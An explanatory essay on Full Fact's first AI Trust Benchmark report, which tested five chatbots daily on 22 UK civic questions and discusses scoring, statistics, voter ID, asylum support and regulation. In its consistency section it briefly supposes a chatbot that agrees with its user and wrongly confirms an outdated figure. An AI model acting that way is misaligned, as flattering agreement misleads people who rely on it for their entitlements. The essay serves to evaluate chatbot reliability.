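# Full Fact's First AI Trust Benchmark Report: Inconsistent Chatbot Answers and Unwarranted Confidence

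## Full Fact, AI chatbots and what "confidence" means

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* examines how reliably AI chatbots answer factual questions about public life in the United Kingdom. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published it in October 2026 as the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and Full Fact's staff put theirs to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The report's main claim is that chatbots answer many such questions well but not dependably. Some answers presented old rules or figures as current, ignored differences between the UK's four nations, or changed when the question was asked again. The second half of the title calls this "a confidence problem".

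The Turkish broadcaster TRT covered the results on 15 October. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put through an accuracy test") lists the products as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the page announcing the project, says so many people now get information from such tools that their accuracy matters to the public as much as that of broadcasters or government statistics. Google reports 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. Full Fact also argues that AI companies should not assess their own products, so it is reasonable to ask who does assess them and who funds that work.

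### The charity and its funders

Full Fact dates from 2009. According to Full Fact's *Who we are*, a cross-party group of trustees launched it in 2010, and it gained charitable status in 2014 after the Charity Commission rejected its first application. Its staff check viral posts and claims by politicians, public institutions and the media, and press those who make false claims to correct them. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* counts more than 643 fact checks and 74 corrections or clarifications that year.

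Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* says the charity doesn't rate claims "true" or "false", because a claim is often neither and simply lacks vital context. Scoring chatbots is therefore a somewhat new line of work for it. The same page says Full Fact lacks the resources to comprehensively check claims specific to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and some of the benchmark's questions depend on differences between the UK's nations.

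Full Fact also makes AI software for other fact checkers, and 29 organisations in 14 countries used it in 2025. The tools scan newspapers, broadcasts, online video and parliamentary records for claims, score each claim by how much it deserves checking, and send an alert when somebody repeats one that Full Fact has already checked. People still do the checking. In *How AI can help fact checkers* (February 2025), Full Fact said it used generative models (the kind behind chatbots) for questions they could answer from the text they were given, such as whether two claims mean the same thing. It never asked them whether a claim was true, because it believed no model could answer that reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the benchmark tests a use of AI that Full Fact had earlier ruled out on principle.

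Technology companies have funded much of this work, including some whose chatbots Full Fact now grades. According to Full Fact's announcement of a later grant, Google's Digital News Initiative gave it €50,000 in 2016 for an automated fact-checking prototype. Full Fact's *Funding* page records £165,000 from Google and £75,000 from Facebook in 2017, together a quarter of that year's income. Since January 2019 Facebook, now Meta, has paid the charity to check posts on its platform, and the amount depends on how much checking the charity does. Google made another award in 2019, which Press Gazette's *Full Fact wins Google grant to develop automated fact check tools* put at $2 million over three years, shared between Full Fact and three partner organisations. Press Gazette traced just under 35% of the charity's £2.45 million income in 2021 to Meta, to Google's parent, Alphabet, or to their joint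 projects with the International Fact Checking Network.

In 2024, Full Fact received more than £1 million of its £2.9 million total income from Google or funds it supports, and another £353,475 from Meta (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*). On 16 October 2025, Full Fact announced that Google had ended its support, and said it thought the company was influenced by a perceived need to please the US administration (Full Fact, 2025). The charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce. Its 2025 accounts still list about £767,000 in payments under Google's and Meta's names, a quarter of its total income. By June 2026, Meta was still funding Full Fact but Google was not. The US-based Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds the benchmark separately and gave £400,000 for its first year.

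Full Fact says that its funders have no input into what it publishes. A suspicious reader could worry that it was gentle with Gemini, Google's chatbot, because it would like Google to return as a funder, or harsh because it has publicly blamed Google for its losses. Full Fact's *Fighting misinformation*, a fundraising appeal from late 2026, also tells donors that big technology companies cut its funding to avoid becoming targets themselves. Meta, a current funder, has its own chatbot, which is not among the five. None of this is evidence that money shaped a score. The better safeguard is that Full Fact published its questions and reference answers with the report, so an outsider can check the marking.

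### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a product built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more likely next time. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and ratings of replies, so that it answers questions. When a user types a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

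The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A weekly benefit paid £80 until April, when the government raised it to £84. In June, somebody asks a chatbot how much the benefit pays. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) presents a research dataset for questions like this, with 22,000 machine-generated pairs of questions and answers about UK government policies and services. It warns that a person who trusts a wrong answer may suffer severe harm that nobody else sees.

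Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the example model's cutoff was the previous December, nearly all the pages in its training data that mention the benefit give £80. A few may give £84, because British governments usually announce new rates some months ahead. When the model reaches the words "The benefit pays £", it might assign a probability of 70% to "80" and 25% to "84", with the rest spread over other figures. The software draws one of these figures, and the sentence is equally fluent whichever it draws. The user doesn't see the percentages.

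Many products add retrieval to get round the cutoff. The software looks up web pages or documents that seem relevant and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The software can also search a purpose-built collection. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes researchers who built a database of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and supplied the most relevant summaries with each claim they asked a model to judge. For a question about the benefit, retrieval helps if it finds the government's current page. It can also find last year's news story, or a page about a different payment in Scotland, and then the chatbot may give a wrong figure with a link attached. Sometimes the software does not search at all, and the model answers from its training data alone.

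People can use the same model in two ways. Most use the consumer app or website, where the company controls nearly everything around the model, including hidden instructions about tone and caution, today's date, when to search the web, whether to draw on the user's earlier conversations, and often which of several models answers. The company can change any of these overnight without announcing it. Software developers mostly use the API, which lets their own programs send questions directly to a model. The developer typically picks a named model, writes the instructions and decides whether to turn on search.

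The same model could therefore answer the June question with £84 in the app, where a search found the new rate, and £80 through the API with search switched off. Neither result would be a testing error. The API gives testers more control and makes it easy to repeat a question daily, while the app is closer to what the public sees. A score from one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Accuracy, consistency, expressed confidence and calibration

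Accuracy is whether an answer is right. In June, £84 is accurate and £80 is not. Consistency is whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer to the same question over time and across different wordings; "£84 a week" and "eighty-four pounds weekly" count as the same answer. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, through its tone, hedges or a stated probability. Each of the three can be high or low regardless of the other two, as a few possible runs of ten daily answers show.

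| Ten daily answers in June | Accuracy | Consistency | Expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It pays £80", every day | 0 of 10 right | Complete | High |
| "It pays £84" on six days, "It pays £80" on four | 6 of 10 right | Poor | High |
| "I think it is £84, but rates change in April, so please check", every day | 10 of 10 right | Complete | Low |

The chatbot that says £80 every day is the most likely to mislead a careful user, because asking again is a natural way to check an answer and it returns the same wrong figure. Anyone who asks the alternating chatbot twice can notice the inconsistency, but most people probably ask once, and on four days in ten they get the wrong amount. The hedging chatbot is always right, but its user may discard a good answer or spend time confirming it.

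A chatbot's consistency limits how accurate it can be. If a question has a single right answer, two materially different answers cannot both be right, so the chatbot's accuracy on that question cannot exceed the share of its most common answer. A six-to-four split caps accuracy at 60%, and a tester can work that out without knowing what the benefit pays. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though, because ten identical answers may all be wrong. In a test that runs over weeks, the facts may also change. A chatbot that said £80 on the last day of the old rate and £84 on the first day of the new one was right on both days, but a scorer who simply compared the two answers would mark it as inconsistent.

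Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A chatbot is well calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Calibration is separate from the other three properties. If the alternating chatbot had added "I am 60% sure" to each of its ten answers, its confidence would have matched its accuracy on the benefit question exactly, despite its inconsistency and four errors. A chatbot that claims 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right is also well calibrated, but of little use.

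No single answer can show whether a chatbot is well calibrated. One that says "£80, and I am 95% sure" is wrong about the benefit, but a perfectly calibrated chatbot would also get one in twenty of its answers wrong at that level of confidence. Repeating the same question for weeks is of limited help, because the repeats share whatever gap in the training data caused the error. A test of calibration needs many different questions and some measure of confidence for each answer. Chatbots rarely give a number unprompted, so the tester has to ask for one or decide how much confidence a flat statement expresses. "It pays £80" might express 90% confidence, certainty, or no particular level of confidence.

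Of these four meanings, expressed confidence best fits the "confidence problem" in Full Fact's title, which would then be that chatbots sound surer than their accuracy and consistency justify. The report's introduction never defines the phrase, and "wrong on Sunday, right on Monday" taken alone describes inconsistency. But consistency is a separate item among the report's five criteria, and the closest to confidence is transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. This reading also fits the charity's annual report from a few months earlier, in June, in which Full Fact (2026) wanted the law to require AI systems to communicate their sources, uncertainty and limitations clearly. Calibration in the strict sense is not among the five criteria. The introduction also uses "public confidence" to mean people's trust in chatbots, which may be high or low however sure the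 answers sound.

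## How the benchmark asks and scores its questions

Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists kept the chatbots' replies from all ten weeks of daily questions. Staff then annotated the repeated replies to 22 questions by hand, using reference answers that Full Fact calls benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

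For the invented weekly benefit, which rose from £80 to £84 in April, Full Fact would first write a benchmark answer, perhaps "£84 a week since April, except in Scotland, which has its own payment". It would then ask each chatbot "How much does the benefit pay?" every day for 70 days from 1 June, always in the same words. An annotator would compare each stored reply with the benchmark answer. A reply of "£84" with no mention of Scotland has the right figure but lacks a caveat, and the annotator would have to decide how much that matters. If the government changed the rate in week six, Full Fact would need a new benchmark answer from that date, or it would start marking correct replies as errors.

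Seventy daily replies to each of 22 questions make 1,540 replies per chatbot, or 7,700 for five chatbots. In its introduction, Full Fact writes only of "several leading chatbots", but TRT Haber named five products, and Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* also gives the number as five. An AI assistant drafted the Disrupts article from the announcement, and an editor checked it. Full Fact's introduction does not give the model versions or say whether the replies came from the consumer apps or the API, or whether web search was on. It also does not say how many replies staff graded, how many people graded each one, or what scale they used.

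Whether a chatbot is tested in an app or through an API affects what its score means, because the same model can answer differently in each. In an earlier trial, which began in February, Full Fact (2026) used APIs to test three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, and OpenAI and Google objected to that choice. The trial doesn't show how the benchmark, which also covers Claude and DeepSeek, accessed its chatbots.

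### The five criteria

Staff scored the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact published its definitions of these criteria before the report came out, so it did not choose them to suit the final results. Each definition has several requirements, so a reply can meet some and miss others.

**Factuality** covers whether the claims in a reply are verifiably accurate, whether the chatbot has made anything up, and whether it represents the evidence correctly. A reply can contain a real number and still fail on the last part. *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, from the Reuters Institute, a journalism centre at Oxford, describes asking whether Labour's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030. Full Fact had already checked that claim and found that the figure was out of date and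 came from a report comparing bills in 2030 with those in mid-2023, not from any assessment of Labour's plans. A plain "yes" would therefore fail, while a passing answer would explain where the £300 came from and why it doesn't support the claim.

A reply can also be accurate for most of the country but wrong for the person asking. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which developed the CitizenQuery benchmark, describes the open model Qwen3-32B telling a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland. The grant is not available there, and a passing answer would have said so.

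**Transparency** covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, states its limitations and separates fact from opinion. An answer such as "£84 since April, according to the government's rates page, though I could not find the Scottish figure" would pass. An answer of "It pays £84", with no source or with a link to an old forum post, could fail even though the figure is right.

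**Timeliness** covers whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date. The Reuters Institute found a chatbot saying that donations must be declared above £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for individual candidates. The candidate threshold was still right, but the party threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. An answer with the current figure would pass. An answer such as "It was £7,500 when my training data ended, so please check" would arguably fail the first part of the criterion but pass the second.

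**Consistency** covers both repeated questions over time and reworded ones, so an annotator needs at least two replies to judge it. "£84 a week" on Sunday and "£168 a fortnight" on Monday would pass, while "£84" and then "£80" would fail, unless the rate had changed in between. Asking a question in identical words every day tests only consistency over time. To test consistency across wordings, Full Fact would need to ask the same question in different ways, such as "How much does the benefit pay?" and "Is the benefit still £80?" A chatbot that tends to agree with its user might answer the first correctly but wrongly confirm the £80 figure in the second.

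**Civic responsibility** requires answers to be balanced on democratically important questions, avoid amplifying misinformation, and support informed participation. If somebody asks whether voter ID is a good idea, a passing answer might give the case for it (it makes impersonation harder) and against it (it may turn away eligible voters), cite the available evidence, and say where to find the current rules. An answer would fail if it presented one side's case as settled fact or repeated a rumour about how to vote. This criterion probably depends the most on the grader's judgement, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a reply is balanced.

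The five criteria overlap. An answer of "£80" in June is both inaccurate and out of date, so one mistake can lower two scores. The definitions also don't cover how to score a refusal. A chatbot that declined every question about voter ID would make no factual errors but would be no use to a voter. When ODI tested 11 models on questions about government services, it measured abstention and factuality separately, which makes this trade-off visible.

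### What 70 days of repetition add

A single test records only one of the answers a chatbot might have given. If it answers a question correctly with probability *p* each day, independently of the other days, the chance that it is right on all 70 days is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of a right answer on any one day | Chance of passing a single test | Expected wrong days in 70 | Chance of 70 right days in a row |
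|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 95% | 95% | 3.5 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 7 | 0.06% |

A single test would pass the chatbot in the bottom row nine times in ten, and would usually fail to distinguish it from the one in the top row. Over ten weeks, the chatbot in the top row will probably make no mistakes and the one in the bottom row about seven. The difference matters for a product with many millions of users, because even a small daily error rate gives many people wrong answers.

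Even 70 days without an error cannot establish that a chatbot is perfectly reliable. One that is right on 95.8% of days would still have a clean run that long about one time in twenty. A clean run is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below about 4%, but it is little help in telling whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measured the same effect on easy tasks. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts in groups of four related versions. In one prompt, models see a picture of coffee mugs and have to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the related versions. Simple multiplication predicts a similar drop, since four independent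 tries at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time. The size of the drop may not carry over to Full Fact's questions, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the results suggest that even the strongest models can score very well on one attempt and still fail fairly often when they have to be consistent.

The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A real chatbot's errors probably come in clumps. A company might change its search system, after which the chatbot gives last year's benefit rate every day until somebody notices. In the most extreme case, each chatbot gives the same answer, right or wrong, on all 70 days. If nine chatbots in ten give the right one, 90% will have a perfect run, compared with 0.06% under independence. Daily testing is still useful because it shows when a chatbot's answers changed. Accuracy is 57% whether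 40 right answers are followed by 30 wrong ones or the same 30 errors are scattered over the ten weeks, but only the first pattern points to a change on a particular day.

### What 22 questions can support

Repeating each question shows in detail how a chatbot handles it, but 22 questions are still a small sample. If each question counts as one pass or fail, it is worth 4.5 percentage points. A hypothetical score of 18 out of 22 is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 93%. (This interval uses the Wilson method, which suits small samples. Over many repeated samples, such intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time.) A chatbot with that score might answer nearly all questions of this kind correctly, or it might fail more than a third of them.

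Repeated replies to one question tend to share the same error, so treating all 1,540 replies as independent would give a range that is much too narrow. Statisticians allow for this with ρ, the correlation between the results of two replies to the same question. With 70 replies to each of 22 questions, the total carries about as much information about the overall score as 1,540 / (1 + 69ρ) independent replies. That is about 43 if ρ is 0.5, and 22 if ρ is 1, which is the case where each question always gives the same result.

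Rankings need even more caution. Suppose one chatbot scores 20 and another scores 18, and they differ on only two questions, both of which favour the first. If neither chatbot were better, each of those questions would be a coin toss, and both would favour the first chatbot one time in four, so its lead doesn't show which product is more trustworthy.

A small set is also likely to miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives seriously bad advice on one question in a hundred, 22 randomly chosen questions would miss the problem about 80% of the time. ODI concluded from its own tests that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. Its dataset has about a thousand times as many questions as Full Fact graded, and a random sample of that size would narrow the interval around 82% to about half a percentage point either side. However, software generated ODI's reference answers from government web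 pages, and a larger sample wouldn't correct any mistakes in them. Full Fact's smaller set lets people think about each answer, including those on contested subjects where no government page gives a complete reply.

All these intervals assume a random sample, but Full Fact's 22 questions are not one, and there is no obvious list of all civic questions to sample from. In its ordinary work, according to *How we fact check*, Full Fact gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's lives and bases its core subjects on those that regularly top a poll of public concerns. If the benchmark's questions favor the same kinds of subjects, its scores will describe performance on important or disputed subjects rather than on whatever people happen to ask.

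The mix of questions can change a score considerably. Suppose a chatbot gets every question wrong where the rules differ between the UK's nations, and every other question right. It would score 91% if two of the 22 questions were of that kind, but 73% if six were. A breakdown by type of question is therefore more informative than the total.

Publishing the questions lets anybody check the marking, but it creates another difficulty for the later assessments Full Fact plans. A company can correct its chatbot's answers to those questions and leave similar errors elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their prompts, which makes such selective correction harder but prevents outsiders from inspecting the rest. Full Fact could get some of both benefits by publishing each set of questions after testing and adding new ones to the next set.

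### The graders

Human grading is another source of error, and asking more questions would not remove it. Two annotators can agree on most replies and still disagree about which ones are failures. Suppose each passes 90 of the same 100 replies and they agree on 86. Each fails ten replies, but only three are the same. Because both pass so many replies, they would agree on 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts chance agreement, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

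Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* says that people write all its fact checks and that at least two senior staff other than the writer review each one. Full Fact promised to apply the same editorial standards to the benchmark. Taken literally, that would require three people to read every reply, or 23,100 readings if all 7,700 replies needed a grade. The charity could reasonably use a lighter process for easy cases. Reporting the agreement between independent graders on each criterion would show where the scores depend most on judgement. I expect good agreement on whether a benefit pays £84 and less on whether an answer about asylum support is balanced.

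### Whether the grades measure confidence

The transparency grade can identify an unqualified "It pays £80" from a chatbot that had no current source, but it does not measure calibration. A chatbot that added "please check this" to every reply would communicate uncertainty even when it had access to the government's rates page, so its warnings would not help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

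Full Fact could measure calibration by asking for a probability with each answer and grouping the answers by that probability, but 22 questions would be too few. Spread over five levels of confidence, they would give about four answers per level. A well-calibrated chatbot would get all four of its "90% sure" answers right 66% of the time, and an overconfident one whose "90% sure" answers were right only 70% of the time would do so 24% of the time. Four correct answers would therefore be only weak evidence that a chatbot was well calibrated. Asking for a probability might also change the answer, and most users never ask for one.

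The stored replies allow a narrower check for overconfidence that doesn't require chatbots to state probabilities. If a chatbot answers "£84" on 42 days and "£80" on the other 28, while the rate stays the same and every reply sounds certain, its tone is too confident for that question. The check would miss a chatbot that confidently answers "£80" on all 70 days.

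## What the first report found and what Full Fact asks for

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots gave accurate and reliable answers to many of the 22 questions. Some of the more sensitive civic questions touched on well-known misinformation, and none of the chatbots repeated it. Most of the problems Full Fact found were more mundane, such as outdated figures, missing caveats and weak sourcing.

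Some press coverage was gloomier. TRT Haber, drawing on the Independent, ended its headline with "the results are not good" and said the answers tended to be incomplete, short of context or weakly sourced. This description is fair about the faults but leaves out the many good answers. An answer can also have all three faults without containing a false statement.

### Where the answers fell short

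Chatbots sometimes gave old information as though it still applied, or missed a change to a policy or figure. Full Fact considers this serious when people's rights or entitlements depend on the facts. An old figure does less harm if the chatbot gives its date, because the reader can then see that it may have changed.

Several chatbots also gave one broad answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, so a rule from one part of the UK appeared to apply everywhere. This probably misleads mostly people outside England. More than four in five people in the UK live in England, and text about "UK" rules often describes the English ones, so a model trained on that text will tend to give the English answer.

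The chatbots varied in how openly they cited sources for their claims. This makes their other problems harder to catch, because a link to a government page that shows its date is often the only way a user could notice that a figure is old or that a rule covers only England.

The report found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", and in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. If a case means one chatbot answering one question, five chatbots and 22 questions make 110 cases, and five failures would be under 5%. So the inconsistency in the report's title seems to be one of its rarer findings.

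The report's introduction describes these findings with words such as "sometimes" and "several", and its appendix analyses each question. Two of the topics, voter ID and asylum support, show how much a correct answer must include.

### Voter ID

If somebody asks a chatbot whether they need photo ID to vote in the UK, the answer depends on where they live and which election they mean. The table combines the rules in the House of Commons Library's *Showing ID when voting*, a guide by Parliament's research service, with those in Full Fact's *What photo ID do you need to vote in the UK?* (2024, last updated in May 2026). Police and crime commissioners are elected officials who oversee police forces.

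| Photo ID needed at the polling station? | England | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devolved parliament or assembly | Not held | No | No | Yes |
| Local council | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Police and crime commissioner | Yes | Not held | Yes | Not held |

According to the government's guide, *How to vote*, people in Great Britain also need photo ID to sign a petition to recall their MP. People in England need it for local referendums too, including those on neighbourhood plans or large council tax increases.

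"Yes, you need photo ID to vote in the UK" is therefore true of a general election but wrong for many other votes. On 7 May 2026, England held local elections while Scotland and Wales elected their parliaments. A voter in London needed photo ID that day, but a voter in Cardiff did not. A chatbot that gave both the same one-sentence answer would have misled one of them, even if it had given that answer consistently for weeks beforehand.

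The two possible errors do different kinds of harm. If a chatbot tells the Londoner that no ID is needed and they arrive without it, polling staff will refuse to issue a ballot paper. The voter can return with an accepted document later that day, but some people don't. Full Fact cites an Electoral Commission estimate that about 16,000 people who went to vote in person at the July 2024 general election could not do so for lack of accepted ID. If a chatbot tells the Cardiff voter that ID is required, a person without any may stay at home, and no polling station will have a record of it.

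An accurate answer takes about three sentences. Anyone voting in person needs photo ID for UK general elections and for all elections in Northern Ireland. Voters in England also need it for local elections. Voters in Scotland and Wales don't need it to elect their own parliaments or councils, but Welsh voters do need it to elect police and crime commissioners. A chatbot could also ask the user where they live and which election they mean.

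A UK passport or driving licence is accepted as voter ID everywhere, but a voter without accepted ID has to apply for a free Voter Authority Certificate in Great Britain or a free Electoral Identity Card in Northern Ireland. The card normally takes six weeks to arrive, so a Northern Irish voter who follows advice written for England could find out too late which form they need.

Bank cards make the answer harder still, because the government wants to change the rule. The policy paper *Voter identification* (2026) calls the current rules too restrictive and sets out plans to let voters use bank cards issued in the UK. The government introduced the bill in February 2026, and it was still before Parliament in November. The House of Commons Library thinks the change is unlikely to take effect before the end of the year. A chatbot that finds the announcement but overlooks the bill's progress might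 tell somebody to bring a bank card before the law allows it. Once the change takes effect, the same chatbot could rely on older pages and wrongly say that bank cards aren't accepted.

A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when it relies on an official guide, if it reads only one. The government's guide, *How to vote*, warns that voters cannot use an image on a phone. The House of Commons Library also says this about photographs of documents, but lists two exceptions for digital ID, the veterans' card and e-visas. A chatbot that read only the government's guide could tell a veteran that a valid digital card would not be accepted.

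Whether voter ID is a good policy is a separate question, and a chatbot that gave only one side's figures could mislead people even if those figures were accurate. Full Fact reports that police forces recorded 13 allegations in 2022 of people voting as somebody else, seven of them at polling stations, and took no further action on any of the 13. Opponents of voter ID can compare that with the 16,000 people who could not vote in 2024. But the allegations don't include impersonation that nobody noticed, and the 16,000 figure doesn't count people who stayed at home because they had no ID.

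### Asylum support

Asylum support is also a contested topic, and here the more likely problem is an outdated figure. The Home Office pays a weekly allowance to asylum seekers who would otherwise be destitute. Those whose accommodation provides meals have received £9.95 a week since June 2025, according to Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026). Those who have to buy their own food get a higher rate.

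Stirling Council's website gave the catered rate as £8.86 until the council corrected it in September 2026. The figure was £1.09, or 11%, too low and had been out of date for about 15 months. A chatbot that searched the web during those months could have repeated the council's mistake while correctly citing an official page. An official source is good evidence that a figure was once right, but the user also needs to know when the source last updated it.

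"Asylum seekers get £9.95 a week" would still be an incomplete answer, because it doesn't say that this rate is for people whose meals are provided. In an argument about whether support is generous, someone could quote that rate as though it had to cover food, or quote the higher rate as though it came on top of free meals. The Home Office sets the rates for the whole UK, so adding "rules may differ in Scotland" to every answer would improve a chatbot's answers on voter ID but make its answers on asylum support worse.

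### The argument for outside auditors

Full Fact uses the benchmark to argue that people outside the AI companies should check what chatbots tell the public. Its argument has roughly four premises.

The benchmark report begins with public reliance on chatbots. Full Fact's annual report in June included a YouGov poll in which 20% of UK adults trusted AI tools to provide accurate and reliable information, more than twice the 9% who trusted political parties. Even if most people are already wary of chatbots, as the low 20% figure might suggest, wariness doesn't help them identify which answer is wrong, so a Cardiff voter with doubts would still have to look up the rule.

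Full Fact then argues that somebody must test a company's promises against what its products do, because the promises themselves are not evidence. It compares self-assessment to marking one's own homework. The argument seems right even if every company is honest, because developers test what they think matters. A company in California could run thousands of careful tests without asking about voter ID at a Welsh council election.

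The third premise is that people in the industry accept this. Full Fact cites the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there is now broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. These auditors, who could not be embedded in the companies, would have access to their systems, verify that the systems are safe, and report to regulators, academics and other outside experts. This is useful coming from a senior executive, but it is one person's account of what the industry thinks. Full Fact's own introduction also describes the industry as divided over whether it can be trusted to police itself, with some people dismissing safety concerns and resisting outside regulation. People in the industry may agree more on the principle of an audit than on giving auditors any power.

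The last premise, which Full Fact stated when it announced the benchmark, is that no independent, public interest mechanism existed to evaluate systematically whether these services are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent or responsible. Academics, journalists and think tanks have tested chatbots, so the claim is true only if it refers to a permanent programme covering all five qualities. Even so, the gap is real, because one-off studies cannot show whether a product is getting better or worse.

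If the premises hold, they support outside auditing in general, but they do not show that a benchmark like Full Fact's is enough. The Microsoft executive was describing auditors who can look inside a company's systems to verify safety, while Full Fact's staff put questions to chatbots and read the replies. They can establish that a chatbot changed its answer on a particular day. They would need the kind of access the executive described to learn whether the company had replaced the model, altered the hidden instructions or changed the search system.

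Somebody also has to check Full Fact's own work, and it promises a public benchmark that others can audit, with results published in full. This is a strong check on a subject such as voter ID, because anybody can compare the published reference answer with the official rules in a few minutes. It is a weaker check on the choice of questions, because readers can see the 22 that staff graded but cannot easily tell whether another 22 would have made the chatbots look better.

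Besides its funding, Full Fact has another possible conflict of interest. It campaigns for laws on AI transparency, which it also scores, so poor results help its campaign. In its June report, it also asks for independent researchers, including accredited fact checkers, to have a legal right of access to company data. A sceptic could fairly say that the charity is gathering evidence for rules that would give it a larger role. But it reported a mixed result and stated early on that no chatbot had repeated the core misinformation, which is not what a campaigner would most want to find. Having a second organisation mark a sample of the same replies would be a better check on the scoring than arguing about motives.

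Results also go out of date quickly, because a company may have replaced the model by the time Full Fact has collected ten weeks of answers, marked them and published a report. Full Fact plans a series of further assessments over the next year. These should show whether the same weaknesses persist from one model to the next, which is more useful to a regulator than the score of any single version, though less useful to someone choosing a chatbot today.

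The reference answers also go out of date. If Parliament allows bank cards as voter ID, Full Fact will have to rewrite its answer on the subject when the change takes effect. Keeping 22 answers current is manageable, but doing the same for 22,000 would be a lot of work.

### What UK bodies want from the law

If a chatbot wrongly told a Welsh voter that they needed photo ID for a Senedd election, and the voter stayed at home, the company would probably not have broken any duty under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act is the UK's main law on harmful online content.

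Some chatbots are outside that law. Full Fact's June report explains that Ofcom, the communications regulator, confirmed in 2025 that the Act does not cover chatbots that do not search websites or databases, let users interact with each other or generate pornography. Whether the Act covers a model might therefore depend on whether web search is switched on. Either way, the Act would do little for the Welsh voter, because it deals with false information only where it overlaps with certain crimes or certain harms to children, and a wrong answer about polling rules is normally neither. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government extend the earlier Act to more kinds of generative AI, but Full Fact says that extension also focuses on illegal content and the use of AI to commit certain offences.

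Full Fact wants a new duty on providers of widely used AI systems to cite sources where they are available, indicate when information is incomplete or contested, and explain how their systems generate answers. This duty would matter most in health, politics and finance. Full Fact also wants the Online Safety Act to require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, as EU law already does. Equivalent duties would apply to AI systems that the Act does not cover. Independent overseers would check that companies complied.

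A company could technically meet the transparency duty by attaching the same warning to every answer. Full Fact seems aware of this, since it asks for "meaningful" transparency and for standards that make the measures accurate and usable in practice. To enforce this, a regulator would have to test whether warnings appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which would take repeated testing like the benchmark's.

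Full Fact also proposes that AI systems give more prominence to reliable public interest information during elections and crises. Companies or officials would then have to decide which sources are reliable, which is a sensitive power during an election. As safeguards, Full Fact asks for public thresholds for when the measures start and clear accountability for the choice of sources, and it suggests Council of Europe guidance as a model.

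Full Fact also wants researchers to have better access to data from platforms, search engines and AI systems. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets the government require platforms to share data with online safety researchers, but ministers have to make the detailed rules. Full Fact warns that a right to data in the EU has not always led to useful access, so the effect of such a right depends largely on enforcement.

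Others want the government to act too. Demos, a think tank, has urged it to close the regulatory gap on AI services during elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Demos found errors in its own tests, including wrong information about voter ID. The House of Commons science and technology committee concluded in 2025 that the Online Safety Act could not keep the public safe because Parliament had not designed it to deal with misinformation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found that the public was much more comfortable with mandatory safety checks on AI than with voluntary ones.

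According to Full Fact, the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections in the UK, has made narrower requests related to AI. It has suggested clear labels on AI-generated campaign material, particularly in election periods, and wants Parliament to update the offence of making false statements about a candidate. In late 2025 a fake video showed the MP George Freeman announcing that he had joined another party, and the Commission pointed out that the police could not use that offence because the video appeared outside the regulated campaign period. The Commission has also argued that regulators and researchers need access to platform data and to the workings of social media algorithms. These measures would help against fakes and organised deception, but none would require chatbots to give accurate information about polling rules.

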